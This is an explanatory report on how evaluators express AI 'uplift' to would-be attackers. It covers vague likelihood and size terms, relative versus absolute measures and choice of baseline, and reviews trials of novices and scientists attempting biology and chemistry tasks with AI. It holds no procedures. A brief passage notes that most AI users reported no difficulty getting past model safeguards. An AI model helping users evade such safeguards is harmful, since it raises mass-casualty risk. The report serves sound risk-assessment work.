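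An evaluator could write that there is "some possibility" that a model would help with an attack, or that it is "quite uncertain" whether the model would. If readers respond as they did to the treatment, the first wording will make them think about the attack and want safeguards, while the second will make them think about how the attack could fail. The evaluator will then have recommended a policy without intending to, and a scale that gives each phrase a fixed probability cannot prevent this.

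Another drawback of negative wording is that readers agree less about what it means. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of best guesses was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Research by Teigen and others suggests this is partly because people often use "unlikely" or "improbable" for things that never happen, such as an exam grade that nobody has ever received, rather than for things that happen occasionally. Some readers of "It is very unlikely that the model will help a novice carry out an attack" may conclude that this will never happen.

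The wording can also affect whether readers trust the author. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain about the IPCC's vocabulary. Some of the panel's terms led people to think that scientists were divided, or that the predictions were extreme or implausible. A warning about a catastrophic attack already sounds extreme to many people, so its author has particular reason to avoid phrases that would further reduce their trust.

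The severity of an outcome can also change how readers interpret a probability word. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people gave a probability word a higher number when it described a severe environmental outcome than when it described a milder one. The same effect would raise readers' estimates for a mass-casualty attack. A reader might take "unlikely" to mean 15% in a sentence about spam and 25% in a sentence about a pathogen, even though the evaluator meant the same probability in both.

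Finally, readers give the same expression a higher number when it describes something they expect to happen often, as Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986. A "good chance" of rain suggests a higher probability in a wet month than in a dry one. Wintle and colleagues note that even weather forecasters, who are trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, vary as much as anyone else in their interpretations when the context changes.

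Most readers would take a probability word to mean a lower probability when it describes a mass-casualty attack, because such attacks are very rare. But a reader who believes that AI has already made them much more common would take the same word to mean a higher probability. The two could discuss the sentence without noticing that they disagree about how common these attacks have already become, rather than about the forecast.

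Severity and rarity usually go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton studied both in 1990. In the evaluator's sentence, the two have opposite effects on how a reader interprets the probability word. No experiment provides a formula for the net effect on a particular reader, so the evaluator can't correct for it by choosing a slightly stronger or weaker word. Stating the intended probability and how often comparable attacks have happened would remove most of the guesswork.

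### Words for size

Evaluators also describe uplift as "moderate", "significant" or "meaningful". Researchers have studied these words far less than likelihood terms, but Ho and colleagues quote a manager of intelligence analysts who complained of "a huge problem of language used to convey probability and importance/magnitude".

The closest experimental evidence comes from the climate sentences. One called it very unlikely that an ocean current would undergo a "large abrupt transition" this century. Budescu and colleagues point out that two readers could disagree about this because they read "very unlikely" differently, or because they have different ideas of what counts as large and abrupt. A vague event may also affect how people read the likelihood term. Participants gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about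 a four-metre rise in sea level. This is weak evidence because the sentences differed in other ways. But the result makes sense, because a reader can always imagine a mild version of a vague event, and mild versions are more probable.

Even a perfect likelihood scale would not settle such disagreements. Two readers of "The model is unlikely to give novices significant uplift" may both take "unlikely" to mean 20%. But if one counts any measurable improvement as significant, and the other counts only help that lets a novice complete an attack, they will understand the sentence as very different forecasts.

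A second problem with "significant" is that statisticians use it for a result that would seldom occur by chance if there were no real effect. A trial with many thousands of participants might find a statistically significant gain of one percentage point, which hardly anyone would call significant in the ordinary sense, while a gain of 15 points in a small trial might not be statistically significant. An official who reads that a study "found no significant uplift" may think the uplift was small, when the study had too few participants to measure it.

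"Meaningful" depends on what the reader has to decide. A few hours saved on background reading might be meaningful to a researcher who studies how people use chatbots, but not to a biosecurity official. "Moderate" means between small and large, but authors usually don't say what small and large uplift would be, so readers have to supply their own definitions. If assumptions about what is normal affect these words as they affect probability words, people who expect AI to transform crime will take "moderate" to mean a larger gain than people who expect little from it.

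Researchers could test this with membership functions, by asking officials and developers how well "moderate uplift" describes a rise in a novice's success rate from 10% to 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and so on. If the two groups' functions barely overlapped, the word would be useless for communication between them. If they overlapped well, the points where the function for "moderate" crosses those for "small" and "large" would provide a scale. Until somebody does this for uplift, evaluators can define the words themselves. The experiments on likelihood terms suggest that a definition in an appendix would have little effect, so the number should appear in the sentence, as in "a gain of 12 percentage points (moderate)".

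### From the public to security officials

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, rather than security officials, who read assessments for a living. The few studies of professionals suggest that they do somewhat better but make the same kinds of mistake.

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, asked 41 intelligence analysts and several hundred non-experts what numbers they took "likely" and "unlikely" to mean. Each person gave a best guess and a lowest and highest value, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts gave numbers that contradicted one another, such as a best guess outside their own range. Because these contradictions arose within a single session, no scale could have matched all of these people's answers.

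Both groups also confused likelihood with confidence, a mistake that professional training had not removed. A statement that confidence is low should widen a reader's range and leave its centre roughly where it was. In the experiment, the confidence rating shifted the range more than it changed its width. An official who reads that an evaluator has low confidence in a judgment may therefore think the event less likely. The American rule about separate sentences is meant to prevent this.

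*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) reports a test of how 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets interpreted the British terms. The participants saw a chart that linked twelve people to an insurgent group, with a likelihood term on each link, and estimated the probability that each person was a member. Their estimates varied widely, did not fully match the official scales, and were not always the same when a participant saw a term twice. The researchers also tried replacing the words with lines of varying darkness or thickness, and found that darkness worked about as well as words but thickness worked less well.

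These participants were reading in a second language, as many officials do when allies share an assessment in English. The study is therefore a good guide to how international readers interpret probability words, but a less certain guide to how British or American officials do.

The people who act on uplift judgments mostly read assessments, but the professionals in these studies were either analysts, who write them, or officer cadets. Dhami and colleagues mention an early study in which readers of intelligence assessments gave probability terms lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. This is a single old result, but if it still holds, officials would tend to take a warning less seriously than its author intended.

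The public experiments are therefore a better guide to the kinds of error officials make than to the size of those errors. A minister may not read "very unlikely" as 33%, as a group of mostly students in Illinois did. Wintle and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers followed the official scale more closely (a correlation of 0.25), so technical officials may do better than the public did. Officials can also ask the author what a phrase means, as the head of the State Department's planning staff did in 1951. But they also have strong assumptions about threats, which could distort their reading of a likelihood term more than a student's vague impressions would.

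Instead of relying on these samples, an evaluator who knows the audience can show a judgment's key sentence to ten intended readers before publishing it. Each reader gives a best guess, a lowest value and a highest value for the probability they think it means. If the answers run from 5% to 60%, the sentence needs rewriting.

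## What is the difference between relative and absolute uplift?

If AI raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, we can accurately describe the result as a fivefold increase or as a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The first is the relative uplift and the second is the absolute uplift. A number beside a word such as "moderate" therefore helps readers only if they know whether it is relative or absolute and what the baseline is.

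### The formulas

Let p₀ be an actor's chance of success at baseline and p₁ the same actor's chance with AI.

- Absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀, in percentage points
- Relative uplift = p₁ ÷ p₀, as a multiple
- Odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

If AI raises an actor's success rate from 10% to 20%, the absolute uplift is 10 percentage points and the relative uplift is a ratio of 2. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so the odds ratio is 2.25. If the actor does worse with AI, the absolute uplift is negative, and the relative uplift and the odds ratio are both below 1. The word "uplift" hides this possibility because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out, it implies an improvement.

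Relative uplift can make a small change look large when the baseline is tiny. A rise from one in a million to five in a million is fivefold, and so is a rise from 10% to 50%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would matter far more than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks kill far more people. When the baseline is high, relative uplift can make a large change look small. An actor who already succeeds 80% of the time cannot have a relative uplift above 1.25. If AI raised that actor's success rate to 99%, the relative uplift would be only about 1.24, even though the failure rate would have fallen from 20% to 1%.

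A small absolute uplift can be serious when an actor makes many attempts. If the success rate of a scam message rises by 0.01 percentage points, a million messages will claim 100 more victims.

An odds ratio is more useful than a ratio of success rates for applying one group's result to another, because it can't produce a success rate above 100%. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* reports that medical researchers have found relative measures more consistent on average than absolute ones, so someone might take a ratio from one trial and multiply it by another group's baseline. For a state with an 80% baseline, a fivefold uplift gives an impossible success rate of 400%, while an odds ratio of 5 gives about 95%. Both calculations assume that AI helps a state as much as it helps a novice, which is doubtful because states already employ experts.

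Readers easily mistake an odds ratio for relative uplift. The two are almost equal when success is rare, but the odds ratio is larger when success is common. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them. The researchers give a confidence interval for an odds ratio beside this figure, and say that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a relative uplift of roughly 3.5. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 5% baseline to 18%, so 4.16 is probably an odds ratio.

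### Three actors compared

Suppose AI makes three types of actor more likely to succeed at some harmful task, and each type makes a certain number of attempts per year. All the figures are invented.

| | Novices | Skilled groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at baseline | 0.1% | 10% | 80% |
| Success with AI | 0.5% | 20% | 84% |
| Relative uplift | 5 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Absolute uplift per attempt | 0.4 points | 10 points | 4 points |
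| Attempts | 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Expected successes at baseline | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected successes with AI | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Extra successes | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

Novices have the largest relative uplift and states the smallest, but skilled groups have the largest absolute uplift per attempt and novices the smallest. Novices also have the most extra successes in total, because a small gain over 1,000 attempts adds up to more than a large gain over 20. An evaluator could truthfully write that the model "helps novices most" or that it "helps skilled groups most", and a reader who saw only one of these sentences would have no reason to suspect that the other was also true.

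The totals matter too. States gain almost nothing from AI in this example, but they still succeed more often than skilled groups do. A defender who planned only around uplift would neglect states.

Evaluators sometimes mix the two measures unintentionally. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's method for judging whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It defines material uplift as a "relative increase" in capability, apparently meaning relative to public tools, but the test it uses is absolute. Experts score the plans, and the gain must be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, or 10 percentage points when the experts estimate a probability of success. In the example above, only the skilled groups would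 meet that threshold. Novices would fall far short despite their fivefold gain, even though the method is meant to assess non-experts.

### Severity and the number of attempts

Counting extra successes gives a novice's success the same weight as a state's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse risk should instead be based on expected harm, and should separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur without it. In the simplest version, expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success.

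Suppose one success causes 1 unit of harm if a novice achieves it, 5 if a skilled group does and 100 if a state does. The extra harm is then 4 units from novices, 10 from groups and 20 from states, so states now rank first despite having the smallest relative uplift. If a state's success caused only 10 units, states would add 2 and rank last. The ranking depends heavily on the severity figures, which uplift studies do not measure. AI might also make each success more harmful, in which case the calculation would need separate severity figures with and without AI.

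AI may also change how many people try. If novices made 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000 because AI made the task look feasible, they would succeed 10 times, 9 more than at baseline. Four of those extra successes would come from better odds on the original attempts and five from the new attempts. An evaluator who thinks there is a 30% chance that attempts will double and a 70% chance that they will stay at 1,000 should expect 5.5 extra successes (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9). That estimate may be too high if the newcomers are less able than people who would have tried anyway.

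A model could lead to more attacks by encouraging more people to attempt them, even if it gave no uplift in a trial. A trial cannot detect this effect because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task.

Some researchers try to estimate all these quantities together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models different attackers and targets separately, from phishing by the least capable attackers to espionage by the most capable. Each model starts with a baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI, then estimates how much the risk rises if every attacker uses it fully. This overstates AI's present effect if many attackers have not yet adopted it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws its baselines from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. This works reasonably well for common crimes,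 but there are few past catastrophic attacks from which to estimate a rate.

### Small numbers and "from a low base"

If researchers tested the novices in the example with 1,000 people in each group, on average one person would succeed without AI and five with it. But there is a 37% chance that nobody would succeed without AI, which would make the relative uplift undefined. If five people succeeded with AI, the relative uplift would be 5 with one success in the other group and 2.5 with two. The absolute uplift would be far steadier, at 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3 percentage points for zero, one or two successes without AI. The researchers would need roughly 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

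Real trials are much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) counted how many novices completed a sequence of laboratory tasks. Four of 77 succeeded with language models and five of 76 with only the internet. The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a more than twofold increase. If three of the five who succeeded with only the internet had failed, the relative uplift would have been about 2. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should also give the raw counts and the interval.

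Some assessors acknowledge a small baseline in words. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, has qualified a rating of AI uplift with "from low base". Readers can infer that the actor could achieve little before, and that a large multiple may therefore be a small absolute gain, but not how low the base was or whether the actor is still weak after the gain. A fivefold rise from a low base produces 40 extra successes in 1,000 attempts if the base is 1%, but only 0.04 if it is 0.001%. One reader might find the phrase reassuring, while another might take it as a sign that a threat is growing fast.

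### The choice of baseline

The size of the uplift also depends on what the actor would have used instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 12% of novices complete a task with a new model, and that researchers have also measured novices' success with four alternatives.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 2% | 10 points | 6 |
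| Tools available in 2023 | 4% | 8 points | 3 |
| The company's previous model | 8% | 4 points | 1.5 |
| A rival's model or the best open-weight model | 10% | 2 points | 1.2 |

The internet-only baseline measures what AI as a whole has added. Gupta et al., Hong et al. and Zhang et al. all used it in their experiments. To maintain it, Hong et al. had to block AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Real attackers face no such restriction, so this baseline can greatly overstate what one more model adds.

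The baseline also has to be measured, because experts' guesses about novices can differ widely. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, values the novice baseline from Hong and colleagues' trial because people had previously disagreed about it. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of internet users completed the sequence, so an uplift of that size would more than triple the success rate.

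*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. Fixing the baseline year prevents models released since then from becoming part of the baseline. But evaluators must then work out what people could do with old tools, even though anyone they recruit today may have learned from newer ones.

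Using current models as the baseline shows what a particular release adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for this baseline because an open model adds little risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The framework also cautions that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm the model could cause later.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. They object that a company can rarely measure a rival's model or safeguards accurately. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, and a company would miss this by comparing its model with one rival at a time.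 And they find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A rival can also withdraw its model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a company can do this quickly with a closed model, but not with an open-weight one. Suppose a company releases the new model in the table as open weights because it adds only 2 points to what a rival's closed model offers. If the rival then withdraws its model and no comparable one remains, the release could turn out to have added as much as 10 points.

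Small increases can compound. If novices succeed 2% of the time with only the internet, and each of ten successive models multiplies their success rate by 1.2, the rate rises to about 12%. Evaluators who compared each model with the one before could correctly report a relative uplift of 1.2 every time, while an evaluator who compared the tenth model with the internet-only baseline would report about 6. Reporting uplift against both baselines would show how much the latest model adds and how far the total has risen.

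### Time, cost and scale

Success rates are a poor measure of how much AI helps actors with tasks they can already do. A fraud gang can write a convincing message without AI, so AI can't raise its success rate much. But AI might let the gang write 1,000 messages in the time it used to take to write 50.

Evaluators can also report savings in absolute or relative terms, and relative terms can again confuse readers. If AI cuts a job from ten weeks to six, it saves four weeks. Evaluators could describe that same change as 40% less time per job or as letting the actor do 67% more jobs in a year.

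Lower costs can lead to more attempts. Suppose that AI leaves a state's success rate at 80% but cuts the cost of each attempt by three quarters. Neither absolute nor relative uplift in the success rate shows an effect. But the budget that paid for five attempts now pays for twenty, so expected successes rise from 4 to 16.

A time limit can make a gain in speed look like a gain in success. If novices need ten weeks without AI and seven with it, only those with AI will succeed in an eight-week trial. If the trial lasts twelve weeks, both groups will finish and there will be no uplift in success. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, people with language models finished a cell-culture task about six days sooner, but the difference in completion rates was not statistically significant. Evaluators should therefore state the time limit whenever they report a success rate.

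Comparing completion times only among people who finish can also be misleading. For example, only the most capable fifth of people might finish without AI, in an average of five weeks, while most people might finish with it, including slower ones, in an average of seven. AI would then appear to slow people down, even though it helped more of them finish.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred. Detailed descriptions are a good way to find out where a model helps, but an official deciding how much to spend on defences still needs an estimate of how many more attackers would succeed, or how much sooner.

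### A model's own test score

A model's score on a biology test shows what the model can do by itself, not what a person can do with or without it. A score of 60% is therefore neither p₀ nor p₁, and it does not mean that the model gives anyone an uplift of 60 points.

People often get less out of a model than it could give them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, Zhang and colleagues found that models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using models scored 42.2%. Novices with models can also outperform the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, they scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. An evaluator therefore can't treat a model's score as an upper or a lower limit on what its users will achieve.

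Laboratory work widens the gap because written questions do not test manual skill, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, notes that models are approaching top marks on many benchmarks and that uplift studies can be harder tests, closer to the real risk.

If an AI agent carries out the whole task by itself, however, its success rate is a reasonable estimate of p₁ for a user who only gives the instruction. The evaluator still needs to know p₀, that user's chance of success without the agent.

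### How relative and absolute figures affect readers

Medical researchers have studied for decades how people respond to relative and absolute figures. The largest summary is Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues of 35 studies with 83 comparisons. In one of its examples, a drug reduces the share of people who break a hip from 10% to 5%, which is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points.

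People who saw relative reductions rated the effect as larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and more persuasive (by 0.66) than people who saw absolute reductions. If ratings followed a bell curve, the typical reader of a relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who read the absolute one. People understood the two formats about equally well. The review found no overall difference between health professionals and the public, so expertise may not protect readers of uplift judgments from this effect. However, none of the studies involved policy makers or measured what people actually did.

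Presenting a benefit in relative rather than absolute terms can have a large effect on people's decisions. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, but only 15% when they read its absolute benefit. In another, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw a relative reduction in deaths, and 68% when they saw the same reduction in absolute terms.

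The gap can be even wider when the wording also changes. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, 68% of general practitioners said yes to a drug that would halve a patient's risk of dying from heart disease, but only 18% said yes to one that would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second question also replaced dying with surviving, so the switch from a relative to an absolute figure doesn't explain the whole difference. In *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis*, patients saw the relative benefit of a treatment first and then the absolute benefit, after which 23.7% declined a treatment they had said they would accept. Some might have changed their minds anyway when asked again.

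Farmer and colleagues tested what readers assume when a news story leaves out the baseline risk. They worked with the BBC to publish two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, and 1,093 readers answered questions afterwards. One version reported a 50% reduction in risk, and the other reported a fall from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. Readers of the relative version had to guess the underlying risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to correct, but 97% of individuals were wrong. Their average error for the higher risk was 16 points, compared with 6 for readers who had seen the absolute figure and only had to recall it. Readers found the two versions equally interesting and generally as easy to understand.

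The guesses would probably be worse for AI misuse. The researchers doubt that the median would stay accurate for rare or obscure risks, and few readers have any idea how often a novice would succeed at an attack without AI. But the evidence is indirect, because most of it concerns treatments that reduce a risk, whereas uplift increases one.

Percentages can also confuse readers. Farmer and colleagues point out that a 50% increase on a 10% risk means a risk of 15%, but some people take it to mean 60%. An evaluator should therefore write "percentage points" for an absolute gain and "times" for a relative one.

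A relative figure is sometimes fairer than an absolute one. Farmer and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate for a rare but severe danger that people can easily reduce, as with seat belts. The same could be true of a catastrophic attack that a cheap safeguard would prevent. Medicine's CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials recommend giving both measures, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. The order may also matter, because *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cites evidence that people perceive less risk when they see the baseline before the increase. For the invented novices, an evaluator could write that success rises "from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 5 in 1,000, or five times the baseline rate".

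## What does the evidence show for novices, skilled groups and states?

Researchers know most about AI uplift for novices and least about uplift for states. They have run one large laboratory trial with novices and several small written exercises with trained scientists, but states won't let them run experiments on weapons programmes. Judgments about states are therefore based on what models can do and on operations that have been detected.

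### Novices in a laboratory

The largest hands-on trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were harmless, but together they resemble a more dangerous procedure. The AI group could choose among the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous biology.

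Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, chose completion of three core tasks as their main measure and also compared the groups on each task.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | about 14 points | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | about 17 points | 1.28 |

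The core result is not evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and most forecasters also expected a clear gain.

More people completed the cell-culture task, so that comparison is more informative. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and the chance of at least one such result in four independent tests is about 22%. The gap among regular attenders is statistically significant, but leaving out people who dropped out or missed sessions weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias.

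Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They chose this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished. They estimated a relative uplift of 1.42 on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range if the model is sound. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

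A ratio of 1.42 would add about 4 percentage points on a task that 10% of novices can already do, and 21 points on one that half can already do. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. With 6.6% succeeding on the internet alone, a ratio of 1.32 is a gain of about 2 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9.

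An evaluator could therefore truthfully write either that AI "did not increase the number of novices who finished" or that it is "highly likely to help novices with a typical task". The second wording follows the PHIA yardstick, but "help" includes gains too small to notice. For the core tasks, the probability of some benefit was 77.8%, which falls in the yardstick's gap between "likely" and "highly likely".

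The AI group also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. This would matter for an attacker who could continue past eight weeks.

Real attackers would work under different conditions. The participants had a stocked laboratory, which most novices would struggle to obtain, but they could not ask anyone for advice, study between sessions or take longer than eight weeks. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could analyze photographs of failing experiments. Yet people who used the models more did no better at cell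 culture.

### Wrong advice and missing skill

Better models might help novices only a little if they failed because laboratory work takes practice, but could help them a great deal if they failed because the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate these explanations using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation.

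It focused on one core task, in which participants had to choose components and a method at a computer before doing any hands-on work. The original trial counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong components in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

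On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), which suggests that a lack of manual skill stopped most of them. On the new count, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded (41%), so most still failed. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and they had succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice were probably more able than the rest.

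Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. These findings are good evidence that the 2025 result is out of date, but they don't provide a new estimate. The 41% comes only from people who had AI, and uplift also depends on how well the internet group would have done.

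Sceptics of AI uplift often argue that a chatbot can't turn a novice into a bioweapons expert because the work requires tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually comes from practice. The trial gives this argument some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But more than half of the internet group learned cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor.

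Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. As evidence, they point to the many students and amateurs who acquire such skills, including 7,500 who enter a biological engineering competition each year. However, most students have teachers and classmates, so their success is a weaker guide to what a lone novice could do.

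In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory procedure and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But users need more than accurate guidance. Very few novices in the Active Site trial finished, even though they had newer models and a stocked laboratory, which counts against so strong a conclusion. However, a determined attacker might persist longer than a paid volunteer.

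An evaluator who cites tacit knowledge as a reason for low uplift should name the skill and estimate how long the actor would need to learn it.

### Novices at a screen

In the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy on hard biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure is 4.16, which is probably an odds ratio. These results seem to contradict the laboratory trial.

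The study had two cohorts. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between AI and the internet from one task to the next over two months. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one task each, with or without AI. AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also outscored human experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted without AI, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

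Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Participants in the on-screen study only had to give answers, while those in the laboratory trial had to produce a physical result. The baselines also differed. Novices with only the internet got very few of the on-screen tasks right, which left plenty of room for AI to help, whereas most of the laboratory trial's internet group succeeded at cell culture.

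One on-screen result suggests why the baseline matters so much. For one set of tasks, the researchers gave both groups the most important scientific paper on the subject. The AI users scored 53%, and the others 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed AI's advantage because neither group had to search for information. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. But it would make sense if AI added less in the laboratory, where novices could find videos and guides to common techniques.

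A wrong choice early in an experiment can also ruin weeks of work, whereas a test-taker who gets one question wrong can still get the next one right. Suppose a task requires three correct decisions in a row, and a novice makes each one correctly 5% of the time without AI and 17% with it. AI then raises the chance of success from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200, a relative uplift of about 40. But a trial the size of Active Site's would probably have no successes in either group.

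Novices often cannot tell when they have made a mistake, even with AI. In the on-screen study, AI users who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time. People without AI were even more overconfident.

The on-screen study collected many answers, but ten people supplied a large share of them, which makes it weaker evidence about novices in general. It does help address the objection that real novices, unlike those in the laboratory trial, would face safeguards. Nearly 90% of the on-screen AI users gave no indication that they had difficulty getting past safeguards. Developers have since added stronger ones, so this finding may not hold for 2026 products.

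### Trained scientists

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no weapons expertise, tried to write a complete plan for a demanding virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Nobody produced a complete plan, but plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet group's plans.

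The size of this uplift depends on how it is measured. The newer model reduced critical errors by about a third, while the number of workable plans stayed at zero. But a true success rate as high as 22% could still produce twelve failures out of twelve. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group that later used Opus 4.6. This may be because the earlier group had four days to fit in its 16 hours of work and the later group had three, though groups this small can also differ by chance.

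In June, Anthropic compared seven chemists who used Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. All ten had doctorates, but Anthropic described them as "non-expert", apparently because they didn't specialise in weapons. A reader who saw only that label could think the result was about novices.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 to five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate-to-high uplift at most stages of a hypothetical attack, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The teams rated their own uplift, which is less reliable than comparing them with teams that had no AI.

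More than a dozen specialists questioned Mythos Preview and rated its usefulness from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

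For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported a median rating of 2 from biology experts. Of three chemistry experts, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. An evaluator with so few ratings should report each one, because an average would hide the disagreement.

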